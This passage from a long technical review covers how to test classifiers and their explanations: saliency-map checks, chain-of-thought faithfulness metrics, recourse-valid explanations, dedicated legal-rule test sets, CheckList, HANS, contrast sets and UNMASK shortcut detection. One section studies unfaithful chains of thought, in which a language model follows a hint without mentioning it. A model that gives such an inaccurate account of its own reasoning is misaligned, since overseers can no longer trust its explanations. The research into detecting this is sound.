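which generally isn't zero for the 12 "uninformative" features. The model was using them to cancel noise. So the drop without retraining was right about that model, and ROAR was right that a new model could manage without them.

### Checks and explainers disagree

The checks give contradictory verdicts on the same explainers. In the table, the first column of results comes from Adebayo and colleagues, the second from Binder and colleagues, who covered parts of an image with a blurred copy, and the third from Hooker and colleagues:

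| Explainer | Randomised weights | Blurred regions | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Clearly worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |
| Integrated gradients | Signed values change, outlines remain | Clearly worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |
| Guided Backprop | Fails | Best of these three | No better than random |

Someone could defend Guided Backprop by citing the second column or criticise it by citing the first, so users should at least choose the check before seeing the results. I would treat Guided Backprop's failure under randomisation as decisive when the goal is to find out what a particular network has learned, because a map that barely depends on the weights can't show which of two networks has learned a shortcut.

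Explanation methods can also give different results, sometimes with good reason. For the younger sick patient, the gradient gives pressure and age weights of $1$ and $-1$, integrated gradients gives them 0 and 1, and conditional Shapley values give them ½ each. All three are correct because each measures something different about the same two-term formula. Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee that they are faithful either, since Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM share the same fault.

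### What experts and readers make of explanations

Namazov and colleagues compared measured faithfulness with expert opinion. They trained a classifier to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. It reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. They then used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short selection that is sufficient and comprehensive. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages that change the prediction most when masked.

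| Method | NormSuff | NormComp | Cases where the passages neither supported nor sufficed for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.25 | 0.45 | not judged |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

The last column shows the verdict of a legal expert who saw only the extracted passages. Many of these passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. A second expert had picked passages by hand, choosing whole paragraphs that gave the facts in order.

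Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of lawyers. Their experiment can't establish this, though it may well be true. MaRC leads on the two measures partly because it searches for passages with the properties they measure, and when the researchers used ROAR instead, ISR did better than MaRC. Even random passages score 0.45 on comprehensiveness, so masking any text seems to disturb the classifier considerably. The fragments might appear because the classifier relies on nonsense, or because the methods cut its real evidence into pieces. The expert's verdict, though it comes from one person and ten cases, is good evidence that the explanations are implausible, but it doesn't settle whether they are faithful.

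Would people benefit from more faithful explanations? Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 participants and a simulated classifier, so that the correct explanation was known. Each participant saw curves with a highlighted region and had to predict the classifier's decision. The true rule was whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. In four groups, the highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 rounds without:

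| Correctness of the highlighting | Correct predictions | Participants who named the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly matters, since the two lower groups did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even perfect highlighting wasn't enough for most people. Of the 23 participants in the top group who predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, only 12 could name the rule.

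People also couldn't reliably tell when an explanation had failed. In the 55% group, 37% said they understood how the classifier worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection. But the simulated classifier was always right, so the study doesn't show whether a faithful explanation would help people notice a bad rule. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the classifier's correctness and the explanation's faithfulness separately.

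### Explanations in words

A language model can explain its classification of a case in a sentence. It can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Such text reads well whether or not it describes what produced the answer, so researchers have proposed many measures of its faithfulness, which also need checking.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested metrics on models built to have known reasons for their answers. They made two versions of a model, one that treats Berlin as the capital of France and one that treats London as the capital. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. A useful metric should score a model's own reason higher than the other model's reason. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does this, and random guessing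 would get 0.5.

None of the seven faithfulness measures tested on four tasks and two models scored above 0.5 in every case. The most reliable one rewords the first part of the chain of thought and checks whether the answer stays the same. It was significantly better than chance in five of eight tests. Another replaces the chain of thought with dots and checks whether the model becomes less confident in its answer. On a fact-checking task, it scored 0.82 for one model and 0.28 for the other, so a good result on one model is little evidence that the measure will work on another.

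The results are somewhat less bleak than they look, partly because some measures return only "faithful" or "unfaithful". A tie counts as a failure, so these measures score close to zero even if they never prefer the wrong explanation. Using changes in probability instead raised the score of the dots measure on fact-checking from 0.008 to 0.82. The editing also didn't always plant the intended reasons in the model, especially in a task about capital cities and analogies, so it may have caused some of the failures there.

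Training a model to do well on one of these measures doesn't reliably improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models on four measures that alter the chain of thought. Scores on the measures they hadn't trained on improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. A developer who reports a gain on one measure therefore hasn't shown that the model's explanations are more faithful in general.

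Faithfulness can also be judged against human labels. Shen et al. (2026), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains of thought and found that detection was harder for more advanced models and in areas that require a lot of knowledge. Labels can be misread, however. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that one benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers, although the labels themselves were fine.

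A popular shortcut for labeling faithfulness is to add a hint to the question and call the chain of thought unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that failing to mention the hint doesn't by itself prove unfaithfulness, and recommend combining this test with others.

### Acting on the explanation

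A more practical check for someone whose application has failed is to change what the explanation cites and apply again. Arunkumar V (2026) studied this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* for language models that explain the decisions of rule systems, including three for US benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A model correctly explained that the assets exceeded the limit. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

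Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, would reverse the decision. This has a simple logical condition. Let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be the smallest sets of facts that each force a refusal by themselves, given the request. An explanation that cites the changeable facts $\Delta$ is recourse-valid exactly when

$$\Delta \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i.$$

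If it misses any of these sets, the facts in that set don't change and the refusal stands. In the housing case, the sets are {assets} and {home}, so citing only one of them fails.

The two versions of Bench-Capon's data are a good illustration. A refused applicant in type B data fails exactly one condition, so naming it is enough. In type A data the average refused applicant fails 4.1 conditions, and an explanation that truthfully cites her capital would usually leave her ineligible. Real benefit rules resemble type A in this respect, at least on paper. In six of the seven rule systems, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons. (These shares count every possible combination of facts equally, so they aren't rates among real applicants.)

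Ordinary checks miss explanations that cite a true reason but offer no recourse, meaning that acting on them would not work. Across 20 language models, citing a true reason predicted recourse no better than chance when there were several reasons (AUC 0.49). When there was only one reason, the AUC was 0.93 for the smaller open models. Language models acting as judges approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge spotted the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

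The most capable commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations in 92 to 99% of the refusals that had several reasons. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve. But an explanation that lists every changeable fact always passes, so Arunkumar V also reports what share of the cited facts belong to a real reason. Recourse validity only guarantees that some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, and the applicant may still have to find out which one.

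## Building behavioural tests from stated reasons

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of faithfulness, but someone has to build the right cases. For tasks whose reasons people can write down, Steging and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Measure accuracy on ordinary test cases, and go on only if it is high enough for the intended use.
2. Write down the conditions that the task requires, and for each one build a dedicated test set in which all the other conditions hold.
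3. Run the classifier on each dedicated set, score it, and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

Programmers do much the same with unit tests, which check one component of a program on inputs with known answers. In the dedicated sets, a refused applicant fails exactly one condition, so only the ordinary cases in the first step show whether the classifier also refuses people who fail several.

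### Making the cases

A test case for the age condition of Bench-Capon's welfare benefit starts with the features of that condition, for example a man of 60. The rest of his file meets the other five conditions: he has paid four contributions, is the patient's spouse, is in the UK, has £1,200, and lives 30 miles from the hospital where his wife is an in-patient. The 52 noise features take random values. The correct answer is "not eligible", and his age is the only reason. For a woman of 60 with the same file, the correct answer is "eligible".

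A patient-distance case starts with an out-patient and a distance of 80 miles. The applicant is a 70-year-old woman who meets conditions 2 to 5. She is eligible, but would not be if her husband were an in-patient at the same distance.

The values chosen for a test set affect whether it exposes a network that ignores a feature. Steging and colleagues used ages in steps of five years, which gives 40 combinations of age and gender, and made 1,000 cases of each. Among these ages, gender changes the correct answer only at 60. A network that ignored gender and accepted everyone aged 60 or over would be wrong only about 60-year-old men, and would score 97.5%. To check whether a network uses gender, a tester should therefore include more ages between 60 and 64. The patient-distance set doesn't have this weakness, because a network that ignores either feature gets about half of the cases wrong.

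For networks with one hidden layer, the accuracies were as follows, in per cent and averaged over 50 repetitions of the whole experiment:

| Training data | Ordinary (type A) test | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | 98.97 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 50,000 type A cases | 99.80 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 type B cases | 99.64 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

A network that accepts everyone scores 50% on the patient-distance test, so the networks in the first row had learned essentially nothing about that condition. Twenty times as much data of the same type helped only a little. As in 1993, ordinary accuracy doesn't show which networks learned the better rationale. Networks trained on 50,000 type A cases even scored slightly higher on it than those trained on type B.

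Plotting the output against age shows the age at which a network starts to accept people, which a single score can't show. After training on type B data, Bench-Capon's 1993 networks began to accept women at 45 and men at 50. The networks that Steging and colleagues trained on 50,000 such cases switched at the correct ages, 60 for women and 65 for men.

Steging and colleagues built dedicated sets for only these two conditions because the 1993 networks had missed them. Other learning methods have missed different conditions. Steging and colleagues recount that a rule-learning program called HeRo produced an accurate theory of the benefit that left out the contributions. It is safer to build a set for every condition, which takes little effort because a short program can generate the cases.

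### Dutch tort law

The welfare benefit is invented, so Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real law. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code determine when someone must repair damage that they have done to another person. Steging and colleagues formalised them with ten yes-or-no features and five conditions:

| Condition | Holds if |
|---|---|
| Damage | Someone has suffered damage |
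| Causation | The act caused it |
| Imputability | The act results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which they answer by law or by common opinion |
| Unlawfulness | The act breaks an unwritten rule of proper conduct, or violates a right or a statutory duty without justification |
| Purpose | If the act violates a statutory duty, that duty exists to prevent this kind of damage |

(The formulas in the original swap the labels of imputability and unlawfulness. The text of the law and the sizes of the test sets fit the version given here.)

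Ten yes-or-no features allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases, 112 of which carry a duty to repair the damage. The conditions aren't independent, because the violation of a statutory duty appears in two of them. The test set for unlawfulness therefore has to leave out the cases in which such a violation would make the purpose condition fail.

Networks that trained on all possible cases learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly. The more realistic experiment used only about 35% of the cases, and general accuracy was still 98 to 99%. But on cases where imputability was false and everything else held, the mean output of the networks with three hidden layers was 0.875, when it should have been 0. They usually made people pay for damage that the law doesn't attribute to them. (The reported accuracies on this test set, 91 to 94%, suggest a somewhat lower error rate, between half and three quarters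 of such cases.)

As with the welfare benefit, the networks missed imputability because it rarely decided a training case by itself. Only 16 of the 1,024 cases fail on imputability alone. The smaller training set contains 35.35% of the cases, which corresponds to all 112 cases with a duty plus 250 of the 912 without one, so a network would have seen only four or five of those 16. A network that ignored imputability completely would still score about 99.1% on a general test in which half of the cases involve a duty. By contrast, 56 cases fail on unlawfulness alone, of which about 15 would be in the training set, and the networks learned that condition well, with a mean output of 0.018 where it was false.

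### When nobody can write down the whole rule

A dedicated test set requires an exact statement of the condition. For most tasks nobody has one, but people usually know something that they can turn into a test:

| Design | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|
| Dedicated test set | The exact conditions of the task |
| Templates (CheckList) | Some abilities that the task requires |
| Cases built against a heuristic (HANS) | A wrong rule that the classifier may be following |
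| Contrast set | The correct answer for any single case, but no general rule |
| Automated search (UNMASK) | Whether a pattern that the search turns up is a legitimate reason |

Researchers developed all four alternatives on text classifiers, where the full rationale is out of reach but any competent reader can label a sentence.

### Templates for the abilities a task requires

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a procedure for testing language models. The tester draws up a table with abilities as rows, such as handling negation, names, synonyms or the order of events, and three types of test as columns:

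- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. The age-gender set is one.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and expects the same output. For the welfare benefit, one could change a noise feature.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect is known in direction only. For example, lowering an applicant's capital should never turn "eligible" into "not eligible".

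The last two types don't need labelled cases, because they compare two outputs of the same classifier. However, a classifier that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, so these tests are useful only alongside the first type.

Templates produce the cases in bulk. From "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", five negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 1,000 sentences, all of them negative. In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on three commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of that period, after training them on film reviews. The failure rates, in per cent, include these:

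| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." should not be negative | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." should not be negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Changing a place name should not change the output | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Adding "You are lame." should not make the output more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

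BERT's result in the second row is the most instructive because an ordinary test had shown nothing wrong. About 18% of the film-review test sentences contain negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. Presumably it could get most of them right without working out what the negation applied to. Some other failures are less informative about the models. BERT and RoBERTa failed over 80% of the tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." But their training data contained only positive and negative examples, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an output as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

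In a small experiment, 18 people with some experience of language models each spent two hours testing how well BERT recognised duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of abilities found 5.5, and those given the templates as well found 6.2. Most of the benefit came from the list, which led people to test things they would otherwise have overlooked. A Microsoft team whose product had already been through many rounds of testing also found previously unknown bugs in a session of about five hours.

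Simple test sentences can miss a problem. All the commercial services correctly rated "I am a black woman." as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this doesn't make them fair. A different template can reveal much more. They gave a question-answering version of BERT texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is." and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly chose her in only 3.2%.

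### Cases built against a suspected shortcut

Sometimes a tester can't say much about the right rule but has a good idea of which wrong rule a classifier may have learned. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that classifiers answer "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs, this rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of the training pairs it applies to and the wrong answer for 261.

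Their test set, HANS, targets this rule and two narrower versions of it:

| Suspected rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
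| Constituent: accept any complete phrase in the premise's grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Both halves are necessary because a classifier that always answered "no" would be perfect on the second half and fail only on the first. To rule out other reasons for failure, they used only nouns that were plausible subjects or objects of the verbs, and only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each grammatical construction that the test used.

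BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs. On HANS, it was right 95 to 99% of the time where the suspected rules give the right answer, and 4 to 16% of the time where they don't. This is strong evidence that BERT was following something close to these rules, because a classifier that just found the sentences strange would have made mistakes in both halves of HANS. People also find these sentences harder than usual, but their mistakes don't follow the same pattern. Online workers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy in both halves, and three linguists averaged 97%.

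HANS is still in use. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, uses it to check a Llama-2 model trained on MNLI for the same blind spot. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI again, three times each. These are the percentages of correct answers where the suspected rules fail:

| Classifier | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
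|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| BERT (Ravuru and Srivastava) | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| RoBERTa (Ravuru and Srivastava) | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 |

RoBERTa has the same general design as BERT but was trained on far more text. It mostly did not follow the broadest rule but still often followed the two narrower ones. The overall scores (74.5% for RoBERTa and 52.4% for BERT) do not show this difference between the rules.

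Classifiers with opposite faults can also get similar overall scores. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), ordinary classifiers trained on MNLI answered "yes" to 94.7% of the HANS pairs. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the input led to "no" answers for about 87% instead. Since the correct answer is "yes" for half of the pairs, both kinds of classifier must score fairly close to 50% overall.

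A test like HANS is the right choice for checking a specific suspicion, such as that a pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital's metal token.

### Small edits to real cases

Template sentences are artificial, and a classifier may behave differently on real ones. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, therefore start from the existing test cases:

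1. List the phenomena that the dataset is meant to cover.
2. Draw cases at random from the ordinary test set.
3. Have an expert make a small change to each case that changes the correct answer, without looking at what any classifier says about it.
4. Count the share of sets in which the classifier gets the original and all its edited versions right. This is its consistency.

A small edit can turn a film review that says "the premise is promising" but complains that the film "fails miserably" into one that praises a perfect premise and a deep connection with the audience. The correct answer flips, but because the edit is small, any shortcuts in the original, such as the reviewer's style or the director's name, mostly remain. An attacker creating an adversarial example instead looks for a change that flips the classifier's answer while the correct one stays the same.

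Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. For four of them, the accuracies and consistencies of strong models at the time were, in per cent:

| Dataset | Original cases | Edited cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
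| NLVR2 (statements about two photographs) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

The IMDb row shows that nearly all of the model's failures were pairs in which it gave the original and edited reviews the same label. Each IMDb set contains one original and one edited review, and the model mislabelled 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews. If it never got both reviews in a set wrong, it would fail 22% of the sets, for a consistency of 78.0%, which is almost exactly the measured figure. Consistency isn't comparable across datasets, because some sets contain several edited cases and the model has to get all of them right.

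The edited reviews weren't harder for people, who scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. On one of the other datasets, people did clearly worse on the edited cases (88.4%, compared with 95.2% on the originals), so part of the models' drop there may have occurred because the edited cases were harder.

Most edits took an expert one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 cases. That is little work compared with collecting a dataset, but it requires someone who knows the task well. Gardner and colleagues advise against leaving the edits to crowd workers or to automatic rules, since such rules can rarely detect when the correct answer has changed. They also say contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that a classifier is wrong near some case, but a perfect score doesn't prove that the classifier is right, because an expert can't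 try every possible edit.

The suspected fault determines which part of the input to edit. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) had people revise sentence pairs from another inference dataset, SNLI, so that the correct label changed. Some edits changed only the premise and others only the hypothesis. A model trained on about 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. The larger drop for revised premises fits a known flaw in the data: a network that saw only the hypotheses could guess 69% of the SNLI labels. A classifier that relies on the hypothesis will tend to repeat its old answer when only the premise changes, even though the correct label is now different.

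A cruder test is to delete the evidence and measure how much accuracy remains. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all nouns from MNLI pairs. RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, GPT-4o 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On ANLI, a dataset whose makers collected pairs that fooled existing models, all four kept only 23 to 26%. MNLI therefore seems to contain more clues outside the nouns, but the test doesn't show whether those clues are shortcuts or legitimate evidence. Like black patches on an X-ray, deletion also makes the input unnatural. Without nouns, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the MNLI pairs instead of 38%, so part of the lost accuracy comes from the model falling back on a default. Edits that leave a normal sentence take longer to make but are much easier to interpret.

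### Letting a language model propose the shortcuts

All the designs so far depend on someone's knowledge or suspicion. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, published in August 2026, automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. On MNLI it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o looked at 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that might predict a label. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, such as "the hypothesis contains *no*, *not* or *never*".
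2. After removing duplicates and faulty code, 172 of the 625 proposals remained. A statistical test kept those that were associated with a label on one part of the data and again on another, and a ranking selected the top ten.
3. For each pattern, the program checked whether the classifier chose the associated label too often on examples where the pattern was present but the label was wrong.
4. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code from step 1 confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, which didn't see the label, confirmed that it still applied.

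The last step is a counterfactual edit in the opposite direction from a contrast set: the suspected shortcut changes and the correct answer stays. If $x'$ is the edited version of $x$ and $y$ the label associated with the pattern, the effect is the average of

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

UNMASK counts a pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses if this average is a statistically significant drop of more than 3 percentage points. That was the case for nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Some examples (the odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern in the data):

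| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change, in points | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implied | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
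| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The first row is essentially the lexical overlap rule that HANS tests, and UNMASK found it without being told to look for it.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't mean that a classifier uses it. The general point is right, but this example is weak support. The average change of −7.4 points is larger than for some patterns that UNMASK confirmed, and the test used only 27 edited examples. With more examples, the pattern might well have passed.

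BERT also had fewer separate shortcuts than the count of nine suggests. Three of the patterns are versions of word overlap, and most of the others involve negation or words like "never". When several patterns occurred in one example, GPT-4o removed them together, and the whole effect was counted for each pattern. In one pair about temples in Nepal, a single edit removed four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution.

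Removing word overlap also makes the examples harder to understand, because the premise must still imply the hypothesis and the edit has to replace repetition with paraphrase. Part of the 15-point drop may come from this added difficulty. A comparison with paraphrases that keep the overlap would help separate this effect from that of removing the overlap. The edits themselves seem good, since a human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 had kept the correct label.

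### Shortcut or genuine reason?

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on BERT classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews. The patterns it found were words like "terrible" and "excellent", which predict the label well but are genuine reasons for it. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test on the two datasets, and the average changes were below one percentage point.

This result is less reassuring than it seems. The edited review still has to be negative, so the edit replaces "terrible" with other negative wording, and a classifier that responds to negative words in general will hardly react. The result shows that the classifiers didn't depend on those particular words, but not that they recognised a legitimate reason.

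In the experiment with toxic online comments, UNMASK found ten patterns and confirmed all of them on both models. Six contained words for religious, racial or sexual groups, and a classifier that treats the mention of such a group as a sign of toxicity clearly has a problem. But insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, a drop of about 66 points, and most people would consider an insult a good reason to call a comment toxic. The procedure can establish that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether that pattern is a good reason for the classification.

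The same code can help reduce the dependence, because it sorts training examples into groups without human labelling. On MNLI, the best results came from giving more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label, and from training the main classifier together with a small one that sees only the patterns, so that the main one gains little from learning them. This raised BERT's score on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%, while BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by about one point. Much of the problem remained, as BERT was still right only 19% of the time on examples where the subsequence rule fails.

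For toxic comments, retraining only the last layer on groups of equal size worked best. Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups of people, and reported the lowest of the 16 figures. It rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. The method that did best on MNLI did worse than last-layer retraining here, so a developer can't simply adopt it.

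A full run of UNMASK on MNLI costs under $10, which is cheap enough to try on almost any text classifier. UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes topic and style. It also looks only for cues that a classifier uses and shouldn't, so it doesn't look for conditions the classifier failed to learn, such as age or distance in the welfare networks. To find a missing condition, someone has to know what it is and build cases that depend on it.

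## Reading the result of a behavioural test

A classifier can score 57.5% on the age-gender test for the welfare benefit without looking at age or gender. It only has to refuse everyone, because 23 of the 40 combinations of age and gender in the test are ineligible. The networks with one hidden layer that Steging and colleagues trained on 50,000 type A cases barely beat that score, averaging 60.22%. Networks of the same shape trained on 2,400 cases did worse than constant refusal, at 52.14%. Networks with two or three hidden layers averaged about 65% after training on 50,000 cases, some seven points better than refusing everyone.

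The baseline is much higher on the imputability test for Dutch tort law. Of its 128 cases, 112 involve a duty to repair the damage, so a classifier that always finds a duty scores 87.5%. The networks scored 91 to 94%, which is at most seven percentage points better.

### Scores for each class

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose one network accepts all women from the age of 20 and all men from 25, and another refuses everyone except women of 100. Both get 24 of the 40 combinations right, which is 60%. Counting the correct answers separately for each class shows the difference:

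| Classifier | Accuracy | Right on positive cases | Right on negative cases | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts women from 20, men from 25 | 60.0% | 17 of 17 | 7 of 23 | 0.40 |
| Accepts only women of 100 | 60.0% | 1 of 17 | 23 of 23 | 0.19 |
| Refuses everyone | 57.5% | 0 of 17 | 23 of 23 | undefined |
| Tort: misses 11 of the 16 cases without imputability | 91.4% | 112 of 112 | 5 of 16 | 0.53 |
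| Tort: always finds a duty | 87.5% | 112 of 112 | 0 of 16 | undefined |

The real type A networks probably resemble the first row, since Bench-Capon's networks had mostly treated the age condition as satisfied.

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both classes in one number. With $TP$ and $TN$ for the positive and negative cases that the classifier gets right, $FP$ for negative cases it accepts and $FN$ for positive cases it refuses,

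$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} .$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect classifier, about 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the correct ones, and −1 for one that is always wrong. If a classifier always gives the same answer, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the coefficient is undefined. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) computed it for nine language models that decided which articles to include in 24 literature reviews. It was undefined for 33 of the 216 combinations of model and review, mostly because one model, Ministral 8B, included virtually every article. That model found all the relevant articles, which is a perfect score on that class, but its overall accuracy was as low as 1.2%.

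Later work by the Groningen group uses the coefficient for dedicated test sets. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij), networks that judged artificial cases about the right to a fair trial averaged 0.995 on ordinary cases but 0.931 on the test for the hardest of five conditions. The coefficient is better than accuracy alone, but it still depends on the mix of cases. A classifier with the success rates in the fourth row would get 0.43 instead of 0.53 if half of the cases were negative. The two class-wise rates don't depend on the mix, and they show which kind of mistake the classifier makes.

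### A mean output is not an error rate

Steging and colleagues report a mean output of 0.875 for the 16 tort cases without imputability, but this doesn't show that the networks got 87.5% of them wrong, as they conclude. Each output is a number between 0 and 1, and the network wrongly finds a duty in these cases if it exceeds 0.5. A mean of 0.875 is therefore compatible with any error rate from 75% (if 12 outputs were 1 and four were 0.5) to 100% (if all 16 were 0.875).

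The accuracy doesn't fit even that range. The same type of network scored 91.45% on the whole test set, or about 11 errors in 128 cases. Even if all of those errors fell among the 16, the error rate there would be at most 68%. The unlawfulness test has a similar mismatch. Its positive cases had a mean output of 1, and a mean output of 0.018 on its 56 negative cases allows at most two errors there, but an accuracy of 92.96% on all 168 cases means about 12 errors. So the mean outputs and the accuracies can't describe the same set of runs.

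The accuracies seem more reliable because they are similar for all three network shapes and come with standard deviations. If all the errors were on negative cases, the networks misclassified 45 to 70% of the cases without imputability and 13 to 22% of the lawful ones. Imputability is still the condition they learned less well, but the gap is much smaller than that between 0.875 and 0.018.

### Finding a learned threshold

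Outputs are more useful when plotted against one variable. Bench-Capon kept the other five conditions satisfied, varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and drew one curve for men and one for women. If a network has learned the age condition, its output jumps from 0 to 1 at age 60 for women and at 65 for men.

After training on type A data, the networks with one and two hidden layers produced a flat line close to 1, so neither age nor gender made a difference. The network with three hidden layers responded to both, but its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on ordinary cases. After training on type B data, the thresholds were 45 and 50, which is 15 years too low, but the curves rose steeply and the gap between women and men was the correct five years. The distance curves were almost exact for in-patients,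 but the spouses of out-patients qualified from about 40 miles instead of 50.

A network with thresholds of 45 and 50 would score 85% on the age-gender test, because it would misclassify women of 45, 50 and 55 and men of 50, 55 and 60. A network whose thresholds were 15 years too high would also score 85%, as would one with the same number of errors scattered over all ages. Class-wise scores distinguish thresholds that are too low from ones that are too high, but only the plot shows that the rule is correct apart from a shift in its thresholds.

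Such plots have limits too:

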